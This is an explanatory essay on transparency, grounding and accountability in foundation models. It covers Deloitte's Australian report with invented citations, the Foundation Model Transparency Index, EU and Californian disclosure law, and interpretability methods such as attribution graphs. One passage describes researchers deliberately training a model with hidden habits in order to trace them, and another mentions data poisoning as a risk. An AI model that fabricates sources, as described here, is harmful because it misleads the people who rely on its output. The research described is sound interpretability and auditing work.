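# Transparency, accountability and grounding in foundation models: what is missing and what has been proposed

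## What foundation models are and where they fall short

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the most familiar kind; others work on images, video, speech or proteins. The name dates from 2021. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang explained it that year in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, a post from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): a foundation comes first and is unfinished, so others have to build on it before it is useful. They also conceded that the existing models were in some ways shaky foundations.

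Complaints about these models concern three problems that public debate often conflates. A transparency deficit means that outsiders do not know how a developer built a model or where someone used it, or that nobody can explain why the model gave a particular output. A grounding deficit means that no document, measurement or event supports a statement. An accountability deficit means that nobody has to explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. An Australian case from 2025 involved all three, and two government departments have since released enough of the correspondence to distinguish them.

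### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte Australia, an accounting and consulting firm, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system of rules and software that automatically penalises job seekers who miss their obligations, for instance by suspending their payments. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025 under a A$440,000 (about US$290,000) contract. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the report cited an unfamiliar book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a Sydney law professor who had not written it.

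On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of further doubtful references, which the department later released under freedom-of-information law. The list included a second nonexistent book attributed to Crawford, a law-journal article that did not appear to exist, and an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had cited Carney's article in support of modular software design, but the journalist wrote that it argues against excessive conditions on welfare. A query about Deloitte's use of case law followed five days later and appears in another set of the department's papers. Deloitte had attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a Federal Court judge's order in a leading case on automated welfare debts, and had misspelt the judge's name. The order has no such paragraphs, and the quoted words appear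 nowhere in it.

How much of the report lost its support is in dispute. Deloitte and the department both maintained that the findings and recommendations stood. Rudge told the Associated Press that the invented quotation was more serious than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of legal compliance (*Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, published by Castanet). The department's own staff checked each reference and marked many as accurate, including statutes, official statistics and interview records that Deloitte holds and outsiders cannot see. Most of the works they could not find were academic, and a few were government papers. So the findings about faulty software may well still hold, since Deloitte had interviews and an analysis of the code to draw on, but parts of the legal and scholarly argument had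 no support.

After Deloitte corrected the report, Rudge observed, in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, that it had replaced single invented references with five or more real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. That is a reasonable inference, though a careless writer can also make a well-founded claim and cite its source incorrectly. Karp (2025), in *Deloitte AI Scandal*, reported new citation errors in the corrected version and wrote that two academics doubted their work was relevant to the points it was now cited to support. In February 2026, a third version replaced the second on the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

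Deloitte had used language models for two purposes. The department had agreed to one, which was analysing the software code with tools built on ChatGPT's models and hosted on the department's own cloud account. At the end of the project, the consultants also used ChatGPT and an in-house assistant called MyAssist to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte explained this in a letter on 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. In the letter, Deloitte accepted that generative AI had produced the faulty citations and that its reviewers had caught only some of them.

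The corrected version, dated 26 September, disclosed a tool, but apparently the wrong one. In its covering letter, Deloitte said it had newly recorded only the code-analysis tools that the department had agreed to. Rudge read the new passage as an admission that an AI had done the core analysis, and told the Australian Financial Review, in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025), that nobody could trust the recommendations. Judging by the earlier letter, the invented references came from the citation work. An unnamed source told the same newspaper that Deloitte's internal review blamed human error and drew no conclusion about AI, which is hard to reconcile with what Deloitte had written to the Department of Finance a month before.

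The consultants had given the tool their complete list of sources together with the draft citations, and it still produced books that were not on the list. Deloitte could identify which task went wrong, but no disclosure by the firm would have explained why the model produced those titles.

Deloitte answered to its client for the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary of the department, complained on 8 September that the firm had never told her department that generative AI had caused them. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and demanded back the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11. According to a Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, finance officials confirmed the refund at a Senate hearing; it came to less than a quarter of the contract. The firm's chief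 executive apologised in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and took responsibility for a failure of review and oversight. Job seekers, whom the software penalises, had no part in this process. In a companion statement to the report, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the firm had accepted no duty of care to anyone except the Australian Government.

### How developers make a foundation model, and how it reaches a user

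A language model takes in text and produces text. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe it as a function whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. Training sets those numbers.

Training begins with pretraining, for which the developer gathers an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Suppose the text is "the court set aside the debt" and the model has reached the second "the". If it gives "debt" a probability of 0.20, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. An algorithm works out which direction of change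 in each weight would have reduced the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. On the next pass the probability might be 0.25 and the loss 1.39. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Grammar, facts, styles of argument and the layout of legal footnotes all help to predict text, so traces of all of them end up in the weights. But the loss measures only agreement with the training text. A model that predicts text well will give a high probability to a well-formed citation with a fitting author, a plausible title and a suitable publisher, whether or not the book exists.

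A pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore post-train it, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, human raters or automatic checks score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A downstream company can adapt the model again by training the weights further on its own material, or it can leave the weights alone and put instructions and examples into the input, which researchers call in-context learning. Deloitte's consultants used this lighter method when they supplied a style guide, a source list and a prompt.

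By then the model has passed through several organisations. OpenAI, the developer, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Microsoft sells access to them through its Azure cloud. Deloitte, the deployer, built MyAssist on that service, its consultants typed the prompts, and a government department published the output. Each party in such a chain knows things that the next one does not. OpenAI knows what text it trained on, Deloitte knew what its staff had asked for, and the department knew neither. Bommasani and Liang pointed out that many applications rest on the same few models, so an improvement or a fault in one model affects all the applications built on it.

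The people who build a language model cannot say why it produced a particular output. Programmers wrote the rules in the software that Deloitte was reviewing, so a reviewer can check a piece of code against the section of the Act it is supposed to carry out, although Deloitte complained that the connection was often hard to trace. The engineers behind a language model write code that specifies only the shape of the network, the loss and the procedure for adjusting weights. Whatever led the model from Crawford's name to a book she never wrote is spread over billions of weights that an optimisation procedure set, and no one chose any of them for that purpose.

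### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes the reasons why outsiders cannot see how systems like these work. It predates the term "foundation model" and uses spam filters and handwriting recognition as examples, but its distinctions also apply to foundation models.

One reason is deliberate secrecy. A company or a state knows the answer and keeps it back, to protect a trade secret, to stop people gaming the system, or to avoid embarrassment. The remedy is a duty to disclose, or an inspector with a right to look. Where the facts are already in somebody's files this can be very cheap. One honest paragraph in Deloitte's July report would have done it, and the firm's own policy already called for telling the client. (Whether the omission was deliberate or merely careless the letters do not settle, and the remedy is the same either way.)

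A lack of technical literacy is a different obstacle. Most people cannot read code or judge a statistical claim, so publication alone does not help them. They need education, or specialists who will read on their behalf. The Deloitte case gives some reason to doubt how much education can do. The firm told the Department of Finance that everyone on the team had been trained in the limits of generative AI and in checking its output against the sources. Three days before delivery, a department official went through the draft's footnotes and sent back a list of broken links and missing page numbers as formatting problems. People on both sides had looked at the references, but evidently nobody had tried to find the books.

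Burrell's remaining kind of opacity comes from the scale and nature of learned computation, and it persists even when a model is fully published and an expert examines it. She described a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to spot an 8 would mention two loops, one above the other, but the network's internal units do not correspond to such parts. Modern language models are opaque in the same way, with vastly more weights. The remedies are scientific: research into what the weights compute, simpler models where the stakes justify them, or extensive testing of behaviour in place of an explanation.

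It is easy to propose a remedy for the wrong kind of opacity. A law that forces a developer to publish its model's weights does little for a benefits claimant who cannot read them, and does not yet do much for an expert who can. Developers can also benefit when different kinds of opacity are confused. The difficulty of understanding neural networks does not excuse a company from disclosing a list of data sources it already has on file.

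### One deficit without the others

A second Deloitte report shows that disclosing AI use does little for grounding. In 2026 the government of Western Australia paid the firm A$166,000 for a study of university mergers. This time Deloitte stated in the report that it had used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays an investigation by The Guardian. The report still contained invented references and wrong totals, such as a sum of $399 million for costs of $514 million and $145 million. It is not known whether a language model had any part in the arithmetic. The consequences were heavier than in 2025. The state asked for its money back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, and then suspended the firm from most state work for three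 months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

A developer can likewise publish a model without explaining its behavior. The Allen Institute for AI has released the weights, training data and training code of its OLMo models. Anyone with enough computers could repeat the training, but the resulting copy of the weights would not explain why the model produces one invented title rather than another.

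An output can also have a good explanation and a source and still be false. For example, an assistant might look up a benefit rate on a government page, quote the sentence and link to it. If the page is two years out of date, the user can follow every step from question to answer and still end up with the wrong figure.

Even when a model's answer is true, there may be nobody accountable for it. For example, someone might retrain an open model a little and put it online as a free chatbot under a pseudonym. A job seeker asks it for the deadline to appeal against a suspended payment, gets the right date and appeals in time. The answer would count as correct in an accuracy test. But if the date had been wrong, she would have lost her appeal and had no one to complain to.

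## What developers disclose

Disclosure is information about a model and how it was made that a developer or deployer publishes or gives to a customer or regulator. Examples include a list of the datasets a company trained on and its electricity bill. Somebody at the company knows these things or could look them up, whereas the company usually has no explanation of a particular answer on file. Publishing the weights is also different from disclosure. It lets outsiders run and alter the model, but nobody can tell from the weights which books the developer used or how much it paid the people who graded the answers.

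Most disclosure comes in documents that developers write about themselves. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard form, the model card. It is a short document that states what a model is for, what data the developer trained and tested it on, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The large laboratories now publish longer versions, called system cards or technical reports, usually on the day they release a model. Until recently no law required this, and practice varies. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took the matter up.

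### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and several other American universities have tracked what developers disclose since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about each company's flagship model as of May 2025. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its architecture, test results and known risks, and 36 concern its use, including who uses it, for what, and how the developer polices them. Each satisfied indicator earns one point, so publishing the terms of use counts as much as publishing the carbon emissions.

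The researchers asked 23 companies to write a report answering the 100 questions, and seven agreed. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers themselves compiled reports on six companies that seemed too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They searched company websites, model cards and papers, with help from a search agent built on Claude. Two researchers independently scored every report on each question. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its provisional scores and could contest them or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

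The procedure does not check whether a company's statements are true. A company can also earn some points by admitting that it lacks a figure and naming the supplier that has it. This is fair to a developer that rents its computers and has no access to the electricity readings, but it means a company can score a point for energy use without the public learning how much energy was used.

The average score was about 41. IBM reached 95, the highest in the Index's history, ahead of Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller firms that also sell models to businesses. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Averages for single topics differ widely:

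| Topic | What the indicators ask for | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | Size, languages and subject matter of the training data, and outside access to it | 15% |
| Usage data | How much people use the model, where and for what | 25% |
| Compute | Computing power, hardware, energy, emissions, water | 26% |
| Impact | Products built on the model, and their users | 29% |
| Data acquisition | Where the training data came from and on what terms | 31% |
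| Risks | Which risks the developer considered and tested | 32% |
| Release | Terms of use, versions, changes, sales channels | 69% |
| Acceptable use policy | What users may do, and how the developer enforces it | 69% |

Companies score well on disclosing the information customers need before they can sign up, but badly on what went into the model and on its use and impact after release. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy, emissions or water. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost, about $10 million for IBM's Granite 3 8B and $7–8 million for Writer's. No company gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

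Twelve companies published scores on capability tests, but none adequately disclosed the train-test overlap, which is how much of the test material was also in the training data. If a mathematics problem and its solution were in the training data, the model may reproduce the solution from memory, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will handle a buyer's own problems. Outsiders can get many of the tests but not the training data, so usually only the developer can measure the overlap.

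Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason not to disclose their data. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion, and a developer that lists the books it used makes it easier for their publishers to sue. Although the whole industry faces that pressure, IBM earned all 34 points for resources, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency.

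### Did transparency fall?

The 17-point drop from the 2024 average of 58 is a poor measure of how much transparency changed, because the indicators and the reporting both changed too. Only nine of the 100 indicators are the same as in 2024. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and revised the other 36, often to make them stricter. For instance, they no longer give a point for describing a model's abilities as vaguely as "text generation". All 14 companies in the 2024 edition wrote their own reports, but only seven of 13 did in 2025. The researchers had to compile the rest, and those reports scored only about half as high, partly because a company writing its own report can include facts it has never published before.

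Roughly two-thirds of the fall in the average score comes from scoring different companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. The nine companies that appear in both editions lost only about six points on average, with large gains at IBM and Writer partly offsetting losses at the other seven.

Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing facts they had previously disclosed. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens and gave figures for computing power, energy and emissions. It gave none of these for its 2025 model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, a small loss because the arrangement was common knowledge. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use. Mistral is also among the examples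 because its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not, although it still releases other models openly.

Companies have also become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some leading developers therefore tell the public less than they used to, though nobody can quantify how much less.

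### Open weights without disclosure

Five of the 13 flagship models had published weights. Two of their developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, make the best-known open models but averaged 30, well below the field as a whole. Writer came second without publishing its weights.

The open developers scored about 15 points higher on average, but that average covers only five companies, and without IBM the lead shrinks to about four points.

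A welfare department that downloads Llama 4 can run it on its own computers and test it for as long as it likes, which it could not do with a model available only through a vendor's website. It still cannot find out whether the training data included job seekers' forum posts. Meta earned one of the five points for disclosing risks and none of the five for safeguards, and Alibaba earned no points in either category.

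### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. It calls foundation models general-purpose AI models and their developers providers. Article 53 requires every provider to document the model for the authorities, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission explains in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Only the summary has to be public. The documentation for the authorities includes the computing power and energy used in training, which most companies in the Index did not disclose, but the authorities treat this documentation as confidential. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence must still publish the summary and adopt a copyright policy, but they need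 not prepare either set of documentation unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The Code's transparency chapter is built around a form. For each model the signatory records the architecture, the training data, the computing power, the energy use and the ways of distributing the model, and keeps the record current. It then passes the relevant parts to customers, and to the Commission's AI Office on request. Signatories need not publish the form. The drafters encouraged them to consider it, which Wan and colleagues note is as far as the Act allowed them to go. (Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, was one of the drafters.)

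The European Commission provides an official template for the public summary, which it describes in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) as a "common minimal baseline". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the aim is to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights. A provider must name the large public datasets it used, identify its web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically), and state whether it used licensed data, its customers' data or text written by other models. It must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Another firm, Slaughter and May, adds that the summary must appear on the provider's website and wherever else the provider distributes the model, by the day the model goes on the EU market. The template requires only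 a broad range for quantities. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed requiring exact figures, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had watered down the template.

California has two disclosure laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires anyone offering Californians a generative AI system to post a high-level summary of its training datasets, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. It covers systems released since 2022, so for now it reaches further back than the European rule. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, concerns catastrophic risk. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must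 also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely but gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, instead of California's 15 days.

### Who had published a European summary by late 2026

The duty to publish a summary has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later, and for most of that year the large developers did very little to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. In December, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Open Future, 2025) found no meaningful summary for that model, for Google's Gemini 3 or for Mistral's newest models. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still found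 none from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. It assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source projects, and all but Microsoft's, for its Phi model, passed, which suggests that small teams could complete the form without much trouble.

Enforcement, which began on 2 August 2026, changed that. By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where the research by Blankvoort and colleagues began, had found 39 summaries. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in late August the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined its informal talks. By 2 December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Mistral had each published at least one. So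 had DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent, although MiniMax had been the only Chinese developer on the list in August.

The AI Accountability Lab could find no summary for 46 other models that it believes need one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also found none for IBM's Granite 4.2 or Writer's Palmyra X6, although those two companies ranked highest in the Index a year earlier. Answering researchers' questions at length evidently does not mean that a company will also publish the summary the law requires.

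Some of the summaries listed as missing may exist. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) says the researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's by accident, and one summary can cover several closely related models. Other summaries may not be due yet, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish them for models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The list includes Palmyra X5, which the Index had already scored as Writer's flagship of May 2025, so it seems to have that extra time. The same applies to Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and the other models in the 2025 Index, provided their developers offered them in Europe before 2 August 2025.

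The summaries often give little detail. A typical one from a large developer is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the European market. OpenAI ticked the highest range for every medium, which for text means more than 10 trillion tokens. It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but did not say which of the archive's many editions it used. It also named its crawler, GPTBot, and reported training on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and on material generated by its earlier models.

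The template asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gave only kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. It gave the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages, and OpenAI did not say who.

The AI Accountability Lab gave this summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, about average for a large developer. It gave its best grades to small open projects such as Pleias, a French start-up, and Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative. The grades are the researchers' judgement, but anyone can check that the domain names are missing. As of August, the researchers had found no provider that listed the sites it crawled.

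### From disclosure to accountability

Campaigners want disclosure mostly for accountability. They argue that developers who must disclose will publish the facts that matter, and that someone with the necessary knowledge will read them and recognise misconduct. In their view, that reader, or someone the reader alerts, can then penalise the developer. They also expect developers to behave better if they foresee this.

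Developers who choose what to disclose tend to publish only the flattering parts, contrary to what the opening step assumes. In the 2025 Index, 12 of 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the same time. The usual response is to have someone other than the company choose the questions, as the European template does. The Astra summary shows the limits of this approach, since every field has an entry but the entry for the most contested one names no site. Fixed questions still make evasions visible. A reader may not notice when a model card leaves out the sources, but OpenAI's answer on domain names appears directly beside the request for them.

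Developers argue that some facts should stay secret. In its answers for the Index, Google said that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It also warned of data poisoning, in which someone learns which sites a developer collects data from and plants misleading text on them. Anthropic gave a stock answer about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators.

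These reasons justify withholding some facts more than others. A rival could learn something from a full account of the architecture and training methods, but would probably gain little from knowing the total water use. IBM disclosed nearly everything without obvious harm, but its $10 million model has fewer valuable secrets than a frontier model, so OpenAI or Google might still be harmed by disclosing as much. The companies are not consistent even on security, since eight of the 13, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft.

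The law also offers ways around the conflict. The AI Act lets regulators see figures that are withheld from competitors. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Outside auditors with confidential access could check even more.

Someone competent has to read what developers disclose. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that looking inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and that transparency often leaves the work of finding problems to individuals who have neither the time nor the training. Few novelists will study a seven-page form about crawlers, but specialists can do it for them, as the researchers in Dublin did when they graded dozens of summaries and passed their findings to the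 AI Office. In the Deloitte case, a single university researcher who knew the field exposed the invented books. But specialists need time and money to keep reading, and no disclosure law provides for that.

Ananny and Crawford's other objection is that transparency loses its purpose, and may make people more cynical, when nobody has the power to act on what is disclosed. The Index offers some support for the idea that the reader's power matters. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30. A bank choosing a model can ask where the data came from and choose another supplier, whereas an ordinary chatbot user rarely asks. The sample is small, and Amazon, which sells to businesses, scored only 39, but the pattern fits the Deloitte case, where the department got some of its money back because it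 held the contract.

European law has begun to supply some of the missing enforcement through the AI Office's requests and its power to fine. It does less for the people the summary is supposed to help. A novelist who reads OpenAI's summary learns the name of a crawler, which she can block from now on, but she can't learn whether Astra was trained on her books. For a few models with fully open training data, she could search the data to find out.

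## Explaining a model from its internal workings

Disclosure does not explain why a model gave a particular answer, so interpretability researchers try to work out the reason from the model's computation. For most of their methods, they need the weights or a developer who will run the experiments for them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of an output is faithful if it states what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to sort letters from job seekers into urgent and routine. The model marks one letter urgent, and a software tool highlights a sentence about an eviction as the reason. A caseworker will probably accept this explanation, since an eviction ought to make a letter urgent. But the model may have responded to the length of the letter, or to the capitals in its opening line.

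To test an explanation of a model's output, researchers change what the explanation identifies as the cause and run the model again. Suppose an explanation attributes a model's label for a text to a sentence about an eviction. If it is correct, deleting that sentence should change the label to "routine", and deleting some other sentence should make no difference. Researchers run the same test inside a model by changing internal numbers instead of sentences. In general, an explanation identifies a quantity z and implies that changing it to z′ would change the output from y to a particular y′. The explanation is faithful to the extent that the model does output y′ after that change, and still outputs y after changes to things the explanation treats as irrelevant.

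The test can go wrong in two ways. If the letter also mentions a sick child, and either fact is enough to make it urgent, deleting the eviction changes nothing even though the model used it. A large change to the internal numbers can also put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so the output changes only because the computation has broken down. An intervention that produces one specific new answer is therefore much better evidence than one that only disrupts the old answer.

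Computer vision researchers learned to distrust plausible explanations by testing saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A classifier with random weights cannot recognise a bird, so a map that explained how the trained classifier recognised one should have changed substantially. For some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, the map barely changed. Those methods were mostly tracing the edges in the picture, and people found the maps convincing because a person would also look at a bird's outline. Other methods, including plain gradients, passed the check, although this does not prove that their maps are faithful to the classifier. Yang and colleagues now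 treat evaluating plausibility and evaluating faithfulness as separate topics.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons, the units in a network that each produce a single number, are hard to use as causal explanations because one neuron in a language model typically responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, attribute this partly to superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts cannot each have their own neuron.

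A model with only two neurons could represent three concepts: "French" as (1, 0), meaning that only neuron 1 is active, "court judgments" as (0, 1), and "Texas" as the mixture (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 1 is then active for both French text and text about Texas, and its value alone does not reveal which. This works as long as few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. A real model has thousands of neurons per layer, enough for a very large number of such mixtures that hardly interfere with one another.

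A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes in an activation x, the list of numbers at some point in the model, and encodes it as a longer list f of features, nearly all of them zero. Then it rebuilds the activation from those features:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, such as (0.6, 0.8) for Texas. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

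L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on the total size of the features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the price of using features.

Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6), the offsets b_dec are zero, λ = 0.1, and the autoencoder has already learned the three directions above. Here are three ways to encode x:

| French | Court judgments | Texas | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
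|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.95 | (1.17, 1.56) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The concepts "French" and "court judgments" together reconstruct the activation perfectly, but "Texas" alone does so with a smaller penalty, so training favours the one-concept reading. The loss is lowest when the encoding sets the concept's strength slightly too low, so the penalty distorts the reconstruction a little.

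A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a label, such as "Texas". Training does not supply the label, and the loss contains no term for meaning. The label is plausible because it was written to fit those texts, but someone still has to test whether the model uses the feature as the label suggests.

### Tracing how a model finds the capital of Texas

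An autoencoder lists the active features but doesn't show how one leads to another. To show this, researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps from one prompt to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

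Language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each token. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features. Like the autoencoder, the transcoder minimises squared error plus a sparsity penalty, but it predicts the MLP layers' output instead of rebuilding its own input. A feature in one layer can also contribute to all later layers. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

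Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that only roughly matches the original. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original on half the prompts, although the researchers had left out the easy ones. To study a single prompt, they therefore add the remaining error back in at every step, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

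With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. A Texas feature with activation 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 would add 1 to a feature that promotes "Austin". The researchers compute all these contributions and discard the minor ones, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features but loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections can still remain, so the researchers group features of similar meaning by hand.

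In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a group labelled "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

All of this describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested it on Claude itself, settling on their labels and groups before intervening. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They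 then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

That result is hard to explain as an accident, because a broken computation would not produce the capital of the state the researchers had swapped in. Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, especially when the replacement was not an American state.

Researchers can also use a graph to correct a plausible explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained an experimental model to have odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the model recommended chocolate for soup. The obvious explanation was a set of features, already identified, that seemed to represent these habits in general. In the graph, those features contributed only weakly. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contributed more, and training had apparently connected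 them directly to chocolate. Suppressing the habit features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weak path also mattered.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas result therefore does not show that Anthropic could explain an arbitrary answer on request.

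The largest gap in the method is its treatment of attention. It holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when their 18-layer model completed the acronym of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it contributed by directing attention. The graph also doesn't explain any part of the computation that the transcoder failed to learn, which ends up in the error nodes. Finally, the copy matches the original's output on a prompt but can compute it differently, which is why the tests on the original model are so important.

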